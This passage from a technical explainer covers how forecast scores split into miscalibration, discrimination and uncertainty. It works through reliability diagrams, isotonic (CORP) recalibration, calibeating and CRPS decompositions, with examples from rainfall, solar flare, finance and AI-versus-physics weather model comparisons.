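Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score has a split of this kind with parts that can't be negative. Let π_F be the distribution of the outcomes that follow the forecast F, and π̄ their overall distribution. By the definitions of entropy H and divergence d, the expected penalty after the forecast F is H(π_F) + d(F, π_F). Someone who stated π̄ every time would have an expected penalty of H(π_F) + d(π̄, π_F) on the same occasions. That penalty averages H(π̄) overall, because the expected penalty is linear in the distribution of the outcomes. The mean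 of H(π_F) is therefore H(π̄) minus the mean of d(π̄, π_F), and so

E[S(F, Y)] = E[d(F, π_F)] − E[d(π̄, π_F)] + H(π̄).

Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had already derived a similar result for yes-or-no events in the early 1980s. Bröcker's result covers any finite number of outcomes. Under the logarithmic score, the discrimination term is the *mutual information* between forecast and outcome, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, the mutual information between the forecasts and rain is 0.086 nats.

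Bröcker also showed that discrimination falls when a forecaster discards information. Suppose a colleague copies the ten forecasts but swaps 80 and 20 percent on a randomly chosen quarter of the days. On average, it then rains after 50 percent of the colleague's 80 percent forecasts and 30 percent of the 20 percent forecasts, so discrimination drops from 0.04 to 0.01. The colleague's discrimination cannot exceed the original forecaster's under any proper score. If both are miscalibrated, however, either can have the better mean score, because better calibration can make up for poorer discrimination.

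### Discrimination is not sharpness

Unlike sharpness, discrimination depends on what happened after the forecasts. Replacing the labels "80 percent" and "20 percent" with two other percentages can change the sharpness but not the discrimination, because the same days stay in each group.

| Labels for the two groups | Variance of the forecasts | MCB | DSC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
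| 80% and 20% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 41% and 39% | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.236 |
| 60% and 20% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who claims certainty is the sharpest of the four and has the worst score. All four have a discrimination of 0.04 because they sort the days in the same way. Under the Brier score, the variance of a calibrated forecaster's forecasts always equals the discrimination, as it does in the last row. This agrees with the earlier result that the mean score ranks auto-calibrated forecasters by sharpness.

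The literature uses "sharpness" for different quantities. Bröcker notes that some authors call the discrimination term "sharpness". *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) follows an older split by Sanders and uses the word for the average variance of the outcomes within groups, which is 0.20 in the example. A smaller value of this variance is better.

### What the forecast leaves out

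Discrimination measures the information in the forecasts, which may be much less than the information available to the forecaster. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, therefore compare a forecast with the features it was built from, such as pressure and humidity. They split the expected score into three terms: miscalibration, a *grouping* term for the information lost in reducing the features to one probability, and the uncertainty that remains even with perfect use of the features.

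In their example, a feature takes two values equally often, and the event has a 90 percent chance after one value and a 10 percent chance after the other. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated, and the expected Brier score of 0.25 consists of a grouping loss of 0.16 and a remaining uncertainty of 0.09. Murphy's split gives the same forecaster zero miscalibration, zero discrimination and an uncertainty of 0.25, so it does not show that most of the penalty was avoidable.

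Recalibration can remove only the miscalibration. Reducing the grouping loss requires a forecast that retains more of the information in the features, and reducing the remaining loss requires better features. The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true chance of the event given the features. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest substituting a powerful reference model for the true chance, so the accuracy of the estimated grouping loss depends on that model.

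### The reliability diagram and its bins

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency of the event against the forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The ten-day example has two points. The one at 20 percent lies on the diagonal, and the one at 80 percent lies below it because rain followed only 60 percent of those forecasts. Murphy's miscalibration term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and the discrimination term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the overall frequency.

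The diagram is easy to draw when a forecaster uses only a few probabilities. A statistical model may never issue the same probability twice, so the usual solution is to sort the forecasts into bins. For example, a model might issue eight forecasts of 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, with rain after those of 20, 60, 80 and 90 percent. We can sort these by dividing the probability scale into bins of equal width.

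| Number of bins | Average forecast in each bin | Observed frequency in each bin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% |
| 3 | 20%, 50%, 80% | 33%, 50%, 67% |
| 4 | 15%, 35%, 65%, 85% | 50%, 0%, 50%, 100% |

With two bins the forecasts look perfect, with three they look overconfident, and with four they look erratic.

Real data can behave in the same way. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined day-ahead forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, for July to September 2016. For one forecasting method, using 9, 10 or 11 bins gave drastically different diagrams, and the 10-bin version had a sharp spike at a forecast probability of about 25 percent. There were only 92 forecasts, so each of the 10 bins held about nine on average. With nine forecasts in a bin and a true chance of 40 percent, the observed frequency has a standard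 deviation of about 16 percentage points. The paper's preprint gives the number of forecasts as 86, but the three months have 92 days. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts don't solve the problem, because several forecasts often share the same value at a boundary between bins.

Binning can also change the score being decomposed. Suppose a forecaster says 70 percent before a dry day and 90 percent before a wet one, which gives a mean Brier score of 0.25. If both forecasts fall in one bin, Murphy's formula treats them as two forecasts of 80 percent, whose mean score is 0.34. As Siegert explains, the formula's three terms then add up to the score of the averaged forecasts, not the ones issued.

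Very narrow bins cause a different fault by inflating the discrimination. If each bin holds one forecast, its observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the recalibrated forecasts are perfect. The discrimination then equals the uncertainty, its highest possible value, even for a forecaster who picked the probabilities at random.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues assume only that the chance of the event never falls as the forecast probability rises, so the analyst doesn't have to choose bins. Their method, CORP (consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based), uses the *pool-adjacent-violators* (PAV) algorithm to find the non-decreasing sequence closest to the data in squared error. This kind of fit is called *isotonic regression*.

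For the eight forecasts above, the algorithm starts with the outcomes (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) in order of increasing forecast probability, and averages neighbouring values wherever the sequence decreases.

1. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 falls from the second value to the third. Averaging the two gives ½ each.
2. The sequence 0, ½, ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 falls at the fourth value. Averaging it with the two before it gives ⅓ each.
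3. The sequence 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 0, 1, 1 falls at the sixth value. Averaging it with the fifth gives ½ each.
4. The sequence 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ½, ½, 1, 1 never falls, so the algorithm stops.

The result divides the forecasts into four bins, and the recalibrated forecast in each bin is the observed frequency there. The mean Brier score is 0.200 for the original forecasts, 0.146 for the recalibrated ones and 0.250 for a constant forecast of 50 percent. Miscalibration is therefore 0.200 − 0.146 = 0.054, and discrimination is 0.250 − 0.146 = 0.104.

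Neither part can be negative. Keeping every forecast unchanged and using the overall frequency every time are both non-decreasing replacements, so the best such replacement scores at least as well as either. The same replacement is best under every proper score. If the forecasts take few values and the observed frequencies rise with them, as in the ten-day example, the CORP parts under the Brier score equal Murphy's. *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* was among the earlier papers to use the algorithm this way, dividing a classifier's loss into discrimination and calibration.

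The wiggles in a diagram may be due to chance alone, so Dimitriadis and colleagues add *consistency bands*. They assume that the forecasts are calibrated and simulate an outcome for each one, so that a 30 percent forecast is followed by rain in 30 percent of the simulations. They run the algorithm on the simulated outcomes and repeat both steps many times. At each forecast probability, the 90 percent band contains the middle 90 percent of the simulated curves. The band lies around the diagonal, and an observed curve well outside it is hard to explain by chance. A *confidence band* instead surrounds the estimated curve and shows how uncertain that estimate is.

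At every sample size in their simulations, the CORP curve was closer to the true curve than curves from 5, 10 or 50 bins, or from bins with equal numbers of forecasts. The simulated forecasts were calibrated, so they satisfied CORP's assumption that the true curve never falls. When forecasts can take any value, a fixed number of bins generally leaves an error that more data doesn't remove. The mean squared error of the CORP curve shrinks like n^(−2/3), where n is the number of forecasts, so eight times as many forecasts cut it to a quarter.

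### Rain at Niamey

The preprint *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the Brier scores and CORP components of four competing methods at Niamey. The methods were the 52-member ECMWF ensemble, a version of it corrected by a statistical model, a climatological reference forecast, and a logistic regression that used only past data.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
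|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climatological reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble, one of the best weather forecasting systems in the world, did worse than always forecasting the overall frequency of rain, which would have scored 0.244. The decomposition shows that poor calibration was the main cause, since only the logistic regression separated wet days from dry ones better. Rain fell on 12.5 percent of days when the ensemble gave a probability between 17 and 38 percent, and on 48 percent of days when it gave one between 40 and 81 percent.

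The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also lowered the discrimination from 0.044 to 0.030. CORP discrimination depends only on how the forecasts rank the days, so an increasing transformation of the ensemble's probabilities would have left it unchanged. The correction must therefore have changed the ranking. With 92 days, though, a difference of 0.014 may well be due to chance, and a later section describes how to test for that.

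### Overfitting, monotonicity and dependence

In the eight-day example, the algorithm assigned a probability of 0 to the lowest forecast based on a single dry day. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurers, warns that isotonic regression tends to overfit in this way at the ends of the range, where it does little or no averaging. The guide still recommends the method for inspecting calibration, but finds the fitted values often too crude for setting premiums.

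Overfitting also makes the estimated miscalibration too large on average, because any recalibration that uses the same outcomes fits some of the noise. Murphy's formula has the same problem. If the true chances in the ten-day example had been exactly 80 and 20 percent, the estimated miscalibration with groups of five days would still have averaged 0.032 by chance. The 0.02 in the example is therefore no evidence that the forecaster was miscalibrated.

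The fault shrinks as the data grow, but perhaps slowly. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the calibration error of forecasts recalibrated this way falls to zero at a rate of at least n^(−1/6)√(log n). Going from a thousand cases to a million cuts that bound by only about half. The bound holds even in difficult cases, so the actual error may shrink faster.

The assumption that the true curve never falls can hide errors. Suppose the forecaster in the ten-day example had the labels reversed, saying 20 percent before the group with three wet days and 80 percent before the group with one. Murphy's formula gives a miscalibration of 0.26 and a discrimination of 0.04. The CORP method pools all ten days, since the frequency falls as the forecast rises, and gives 0.22 and 0. The mean score is 0.46 either way. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that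 the isotonic versions of both terms are never larger than Murphy's, because part of a non-monotone error is left out of the miscalibration term and lowers the discrimination term instead.

Dimitriadis and colleagues reply that a falling curve is counterintuitive and that practitioners routinely dismiss it as an artifact. The assumption also keeps the estimate stable when data are scarce. Another reply is that isotonic recalibration remains safe even when the assumption is wrong. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) points out that the fit still can't make the score worse on the data it uses. The fitted value in each bin is still the observed frequency there. The user does lose information, as with the reversed labels, where the recalibrated forecast is 40 percent every day.

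The consistency bands assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Ninety-two consecutive days in one rainy season may not meet this assumption. If wet and dry spells cause errors that persist from day to day, the bands are probably too narrow. Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for methods that allow for dependence. The decomposition is arithmetic and does not need the assumption, but dependence makes its parts noisier estimates of the forecaster's long-run performance.

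### Reading the two parts together

In machine learning, researchers often judge a classifier's probabilities by calibration error alone. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examines a 2022 study in which Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas compared ways of recalibrating neural networks that recognize images. Their best method by calibration error was histogram binning, which replaces every probability in a bin with that bin's observed frequency. They applied it to each image class separately and did not rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. From their data for seven networks, Resin computed the CORP parts of the Brier score on images not used for recalibration. The table gives the averages for a set of images with ten classes, with scores multiplied by 100. The uncertainty is 9.

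| Recalibration | Mean Brier score | MCB | DSC | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 4.9% |
| Histogram binning | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 11.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.779 | 0.027 | 8.248 | 5.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 5.0% |

Histogram binning cut miscalibration by six-sevenths but more than doubled the Brier score. With a hundred classes, it raised the share of misclassified images from 22.5 to 51.7 percent. Binning gives every forecast in a bin the same probability, which erases differences that helped the networks choose between classes. Isotonic regression has the same weakness to a smaller degree. Resin's smoothed version replaces the flat steps with sloping lines between the middles of the bins, and it improved calibration without losing any discrimination.

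*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares many forecasters at once by plotting the discrimination of each against its miscalibration. Forecasters with the same mean score lie on one straight line, so readers can see whether two of them differ in discrimination and miscalibration. The paper also recommends the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve for discrimination. The curve turns the probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts at every threshold and plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events that raised a false alarm. Like the CORP discrimination, it depends only on how the forecasts rank the cases.

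They applied these tools to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had the best Brier score (0.144), with excellent calibration and the highest discrimination of the four forecasters they examined in detail. The Belgian (0.172) and Irish (0.193) forecasts stated probabilities that were too high. The Korean forecast (0.184) had the lowest discrimination, so recalibration would have helped it less than it would have helped one whose main fault was miscalibration.

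### Removing miscalibration in real time

All of these recalibrations use outcomes that the forecaster didn't have at the time. For example, a forecaster in July doesn't yet know that, by September, rain will have followed 60 percent of the 80 percent forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, asked whether one can remove the miscalibration as the forecasts arrive without losing discrimination. They call this *calibeating*, defined as achieving a Brier score lower than the original forecaster's by at least that forecaster's miscalibration.

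A very simple rule does it. When the forecaster says 80 percent, announce instead the share of wet days among the earlier days on which the forecaster said 80 percent. With t days and B different probabilities in use, the mean Brier score of the new forecasts exceeds the target by at most

B(ln t + 1)/t.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even if an adversary chooses both. For a forecaster who uses eleven probabilities, the bound is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. No rule can guarantee an error that shrinks faster.

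The bound reflects the errors the rule makes while learning, which can outweigh the benefit at first. Suppose the true chance of rain after an 80 percent forecast is 60 percent and the days are independent. A forecaster who knew this would gain 0.04 per day over the original forecasts. The rule has to estimate the 60 percent from a few days, and on average it makes up for its early errors only after about two dozen uses of the 80 percent forecast.

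The new forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, so a third forecaster could calibeat them. Foster and Hart avoid this with a procedure that also chooses at random between nearby probabilities, as in the earlier result that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowledge of the weather. The procedure's forecasts are calibrated up to a small error and keep the skill of the original forecasts.

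*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning, doing nearly as well as the best constant forecast in hindsight. Any procedure that solves this problem will calibeat if a separate copy is run for each probability the original forecaster uses. This extends the method to every bounded proper score. The total excess penalty grows only like the logarithm of the number of days under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but it can grow like the square root for bounded proper scores in general. For yes-or-no events, the paper also gives the first procedure that is calibrated and calibeats at the best possible rate.

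A procedure may calibeat under one score and fail to under another. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier measure is calibrated by every bounded proper score. But they also construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts where one calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. Since neither sequence has any miscalibration, the difference comes entirely from discrimination, which different scores can rank differently.

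The simple rule above avoids this problem for scores whose penalties never change abruptly with the forecast. For all bounded proper scores, Foster and Hart group the days by the original and the new forecast together and calibeat that finer grouping. Every decision that depends on a forecast defines a proper score, so users with bounded stakes lose nothing in the long run by acting on the new forecasts and ignoring the old ones.

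## How is the score of a forecast for a numerical quantity split?

In 2005 the meteorologists Candille and Talagrand extended Murphy's decomposition to the mean CRPS. They replaced each predictive distribution with the distribution of the outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster issued it. The resulting drop in the score is the miscalibration, which is zero only if the forecasts are auto-calibrated.

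This is the right measure in theory, but it fails in practice because a forecaster of temperature or rainfall hardly ever issues the same distribution twice. Each group then holds one outcome, so the recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on that outcome and has a CRPS of zero. The miscalibration then equals the mean score and the discrimination equals the uncertainty, whatever the forecasts were. Arnold and colleagues give the example of ECMWF's one-day-ahead rainfall ensemble at Frankfurt Airport, where the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm, so Candille and Talagrand's split gives a miscalibration of 0.75 mm and a discrimination of 1.21 mm. One could group similar distributions, but then the result depends on what counts as similar, just as a reliability diagram depends on its bins.

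### Five requirements

Arnold and colleagues ask five things of a split of the mean CRPS:

1. It is exact, so that the mean score equals MCB − DSC + UNC.
2. None of the three parts is negative.
3. It does not degenerate, as Candille and Talagrand's does, when all the forecasts differ.
4. A forecaster who always issues the same distribution has zero discrimination.
5. The uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

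In all the splits compared, the uncertainty is the mean CRPS of always forecasting the overall distribution of the outcomes. The splits differ in how they measure miscalibration, and the discrimination is then calculated from the mean score and the other two terms. The first and fifth requirements are therefore always met, so the choice between the splits depends on the other three.

Hans Hersbach's split, published in 2000, has long been popular for ensembles. It sorts the members and, for each gap between neighbours, compares the share of members below the gap with roughly how often the outcome fell below it. The miscalibration is the sum of the squared differences, each weighted by the average width of its gap, so it is a kind of rank histogram in the unit of the outcome. But the split can give a negative discrimination. Suppose a two-member ensemble is always −0.5 and 0.5, and the outcomes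 are −1/6 and 1/6. The mean CRPS is 0.25 and the uncertainty 0.083. Hersbach's miscalibration is zero, so the discrimination has to be −0.167, although it should be zero for a constant forecast. Arnold and colleagues fixed some technical faults in the method, but their version still breaks the second and fourth requirements.

Another approach uses the fact that the CRPS is the Brier score summed over all thresholds. One can apply the isotonic split for yes-or-no events at each threshold and add up the parts, or do the same with the quantile score at each probability level. Both versions meet all five requirements, but they treat each threshold or level separately, so the recalibrated probabilities or quantiles may not form a valid distribution.

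Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a two-day example. On the first day, the forecaster gives equal chances to 1 and 2, and the outcome is 3. On the second, the forecaster gives equal chances to 0 and 3, and the outcome is 0. For the second day, threshold-by-threshold recalibration gives a 100 percent chance of an outcome of 0.5 or less but only a 50 percent chance of 1.5 or less, which is impossible for a probability distribution. The mean CRPS is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.75, but the splits give widely different values for the other components.

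| Split | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|
| Candille–Talagrand | 1 | 0.75 |
| Quantile-based | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Brier-based | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hersbach (modified) | 0.125 | −0.125 |

(The preprint prints 0.81 for the quantile-based miscalibration, because its formula omits the factor of 2 that turns quantile scores into the CRPS.)

### Recalibrating whole distributions

Arnold and colleagues needed a recalibration that learns from several different forecasts at once and still produces proper distributions. They chose *isotonic distributional regression* (IDR), which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting introduced as a general way of estimating distributions in *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019).

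In the simplest case, each forecast is a single number. IDR assigns a distribution to each day under the rule that no quantile may decrease as the forecast increases. Among all assignments that obey this rule, IDR picks the one with the lowest mean CRPS. Henzi and colleagues proved that there is exactly one such assignment.

The recalibrated forecast is found one threshold at a time. Each day gets a 1 if its outcome was at or below the threshold and a 0 otherwise, and the days are sorted from lowest forecast to highest. The sequence should fall from 1 to 0 as the forecasts rise. Wherever it rises instead, the neighbouring values are averaged, as in the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm for events. The procedure is repeated with each observed outcome as the threshold.

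| Forecast | Outcome | 16 °C or less | 19 °C or less | 21 °C or less | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 16 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | certainly 16 °C |
| 18 °C | 21 °C | 0 | 0, averaged to ½ | 1 | 19 or 21 °C, equal chances |
| 20 °C | 19 °C | 0 | 1, averaged to ½ | 1 | 19 or 21 °C, equal chances |
| 24 °C | 25 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | certainly 25 °C |

Here the recalibrated probabilities at different thresholds always form a valid cumulative distribution, because the days stay in the same order at every threshold. Raising the threshold can only change outcomes from 0 to 1, so no recalibrated probability can fall.

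The original forecasts have a mean CRPS of 1.5 °C, which equals their mean absolute error. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.25 °C, and a constant forecast made of the four outcomes scores 1.81 °C. Subtracting the recalibrated score from the other two gives a miscalibration of 1.25 °C and a discrimination of 1.56 °C. These numbers mean little with only four days, because the recalibrated forecasts for two of the days each put all their probability on a single observed outcome.

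Henzi and colleagues also proved that the same solution is best under a large family of proper scores, including versions of the CRPS that give extra weight to some thresholds or quantiles. This makes the choice of the CRPS as the criterion less important. The family excludes the logarithmic score, because IDR puts all its probability on values that have already occurred and so has no density. Arnold and colleagues know of no recalibration method for that score with comparable guarantees.

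### The isotonicity-based split

When the forecasts are distributions, Arnold and colleagues order them by comparing CDFs. One forecast counts as higher than another if its CDF is at or below the other's at every threshold. They run IDR with this ordering and apply the recipe to the result. Neither part can be negative, for the same reason as with events.

However, many pairs of distributions cannot be ordered. For example, the CDFs of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross. If few pairs can be ordered, the rule hardly constrains the fit, each day gets a near-certain forecast of its own outcome, and the split degenerates again. This happens in the two-day example above, where the CDFs cross and the isotonic split gives 1 and 0.75, the same as Candille and Talagrand's.

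The distribution functions of two forecasts often cross far out in a tail. A normal forecast centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C crosses one centred on 25 °C with a standard deviation of 2.2 °C at −30 °C, where the crossing makes no practical difference. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut off all the distributions at two limits that enclose every outcome, set so that the mean CRPS changes by less than a thousandth. This makes these two forecasts comparable, but it doesn't help when two forecasts have nearly the same centre and very different spreads. A looser ordering wouldn't solve this, because auto-calibrated forecasts could then fail the test.

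A forecast is *isotonically calibrated* if this recalibration would leave it unchanged given unlimited data. Auto-calibration implies isotonic calibration, which in turn implies both threshold and quantile calibration. If outcomes run higher after higher forecasts, the isotonic miscalibration equals the ideal one. Otherwise, the isotonic split misses part of the miscalibration. This happens in the earlier example of three seasonal forecasts that pass the PIT check, where cold seasons follow the "warm" forecast more often than the "near normal" one. Treating each season as an interval one unit wide, Arnold and colleagues calculate a true miscalibration of 0.0175, of which the isotonic split detects 0.0032. In another of their examples, the isotonic split detects all of the miscalibration, while the Brier-based and quantile-based splits detect none.

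The isotonic miscalibration is never larger than Candille and Talagrand's and never smaller than the Brier-based or quantile-based miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues computed all of them for the Frankfurt ensemble and for two standard machine-learning data sets, Boston house prices and wine quality.

| | Mean CRPS | UNC | Candille–Talagrand MCB | Isotonic MCB | Quantile-based MCB | Brier-based MCB | Hersbach MCB |
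|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt rainfall | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Boston house prices | 1.75 | 4.76 | 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Wine quality | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

For Frankfurt, miscalibration accounts for 45 percent of the score under the isotonic split and 11 percent under Hersbach's. Someone deciding whether to pay for a statistical correction would draw opposite conclusions from the two. Some of the 0.34 mm must be overfitting, though. The isotonic split also compares every pair of forecasts, so the computation it needs grows with the square of their number. Arnold and colleagues still recommend Hersbach's split, in their modified form, for data sets too large for the isotonic one.

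### What the split showed

The Frankfurt figures come from a study of daily rainfall at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, forecast one to five days ahead. Arnold and colleagues compared the raw 52-member ensemble with statistical corrections fitted to data from 2007 to 2014, and evaluated all of them on data from 2015 and 2016.

The raw ensemble scored poorly, but the split showed that it discriminated very well and was poorly calibrated. Correcting it improved the mean score considerably. The corrections differed in a way that the mean score could not show. The two that fit a distribution of fixed shape kept more of the discrimination but were less well calibrated than the more flexible ones, including IDR itself. All methods scored worse at longer lead times because discrimination fell.

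The second study compared seven ways of turning a neural network's single-number prediction into a distribution, using eight benchmark data sets. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method that runs the network many times with random parts switched off, discriminated well but was badly calibrated. The Laplace method, which approximates the uncertainty in the network's weights, had better calibration but lower discrimination. Methods that learn only from the network's past predictions and errors, including IDR, were well calibrated and often had the best overall scores. IDR's discrimination was 3.81 out of an uncertainty of 4.76 on the Boston data, but only 0.15 out of 0.43 on the wine data.

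### Isotonic or linear?

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, argue that isotonic recalibration overfits and that its large-sample behavior for time series is unknown. They instead recalibrate with a linear regression of the outcomes on the forecasts. The parts stay non-negative under mild conditions, and one can test whether two forecasters differ in either part. A line misses curved miscalibration but is much less prone to overfitting.

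Their method covers single-number forecasts such as quantiles. One example is the 1 percent quantile of the next day's return on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022, which is used to calculate a bank's value at risk. The uncertainty component of the score in this example is 5.579.

| Method | Mean quantile score | MCB | DSC | p-value of calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using prices within the day | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
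| Standard volatility model (GARCH) | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Quantile of the last 250 days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

A calibration test rejects the two best forecasts and accepts the worst. Banking rules rely heavily on calibration checks, and Dimitriadis and Puke warn that these rules can reward banks for using a method that reacts slowly to a crisis.

The method also works for prediction intervals. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* recalibrates each interval by replacing its endpoints with quantiles of the outcomes given that interval, then splits the interval score in the usual way.

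### Comparing models after recalibration

Many weather models issue one number per place and time. Machine-learned models are usually trained to minimize squared error, while physics-based models aren't trained on any score, so ranking them by squared error may favor the machine-learned models. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) propose applying IDR to every model's output on the evaluation data and taking the mean CRPS of the result, which they call the *potential CRPS*. In the four-day example, the potential CRPS is 0.25 °C.

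The potential CRPS is zero only if the outcome never falls as the forecast rises and equal forecasts always have equal outcomes. It can't exceed the uncertainty, and transforming the forecasts without altering their order doesn't change it. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues built four forecasts from the same knowledge of the weather.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Potential CRPS |
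|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90 percent quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

The forecast designed for each of the usual measures scores best on that measure. All four forecasts have the same potential CRPS because they contain the same information.

They then used the WeatherBench 2 archive to compare two machine-learned models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The forecasts covered 2020, with two runs a day, lead times of one to ten days and a grid of 29,040 points. In the cleanest comparison, all three models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, and their forecasts were scored against that same analysis. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for pressure, temperature and wind speed at every lead time.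 Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind, and HRES beat Pangu-Weather for temperature. In the first WeatherBench archive, published in 2020, the physics-based models had clearly beaten the machine-learned ones.

A potential score is useful only if it is informative about real probabilistic forecasts. Across the grid, the potential CRPS of HRES was very close to the actual mean CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. It was slightly too favorable at a lead time of one day, because the recalibration uses the outcomes, and too pessimistic at seven and ten days, when the ensemble contains information that a single run lacks.

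### Objections to the potential score

The ranking of forecasts can depend on the data used to check them. When GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, their ranking against HRES for temperature changed with the checking data, though at very many grid points the difference could have been due to chance. *Beyond the record (2026)* reports a sharper reversal in ordinary squared error for record heat and cold in 2020. Three machine-learned models beat HRES when checked against ERA5 but lost to it when checked against HRES's own starting fields.

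A second objection is that users receive the actual forecast, not the potential one. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than machine-learned models. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied a potential CRPS restricted to values beyond the record and found that GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. Part of the disagreement comes from looking only at days when a record fell, which favors models that forecast records often because it leaves out their false alarms. The rest comes from calibration. In a parallel comparison for the year 2022, with all models started from the same data, the machine-learned models forecast records less often than HRES, and the differences in ranking were mainly due to miscalibration,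 according to score decompositions. HRES still had the best potential score at short lead times. For precipitation, Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, likewise found that a potential CRPS sometimes ranked a machine-learned and a physics-based model differently than the ordinary score did.

Recalibration on past data may also fail to achieve the potential score. In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) found that the PIT values of IDR forecasts for new cases cluster at simple fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3. If a new case falls among k pooled training cases, its PIT is a whole number divided by k. Pools of 2, 4, 6 and so on can produce 1/2, while pools of 3, 6, 9 and so on can produce 1/3, so the spikes shrink as the denominator grows. Histograms with the usual 10 to 20 bins had hidden these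 spikes. Smoothing the distributions removed them and barely changed the mean CRPS for wind speed (0.4395 against 0.4397), but it introduced other departures from uniformity.

The problem is worse for the most extreme weather. In a test by Biegert, Allen and colleagues, IDR fitted to data from 2018 and 2019 and applied to 2020 largely preserved the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES at the 1st and 99th percentiles. But IDR assigns probability only to values in its training data. If those data belong to the archive that defines the record, IDR assigns zero probability to a new record, and every model gets the same score.

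## How are competing forecasting systems ranked, and when is a difference more than chance?

Waghmare and Ziegel describe the usual way to rank competing forecasting systems, which is to average a proper score over cases that all of them forecast and prefer the system with the lowest mean. Checks of calibration and sharpness then show what the other systems got wrong and what the best one could still improve.

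Competing systems must be scored on the same cases because a mean score depends on how uncertain the outcomes were. In a town where one day in twenty is wet, a constant forecast of 5 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.048. In a town where half of the days are wet, a calibrated forecaster who says 80 percent on half of the days and 20 percent on the rest has a worse expected score, 0.16, despite knowing far more about the weather. Evaluators should also choose the score before they see the results. Imperfect forecasters can rank differently under different proper scores, as the next section explains, so an evaluator who chooses the score afterwards can determine which forecaster wins.

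### Wind speeds at Stateline

The wind study by Gneiting and colleagues follows this procedure. The persistence, autoregressive and regime-switching methods had similar coverage at the 90 percent level, but the regime-switching method produced the narrowest intervals (see the earlier table).

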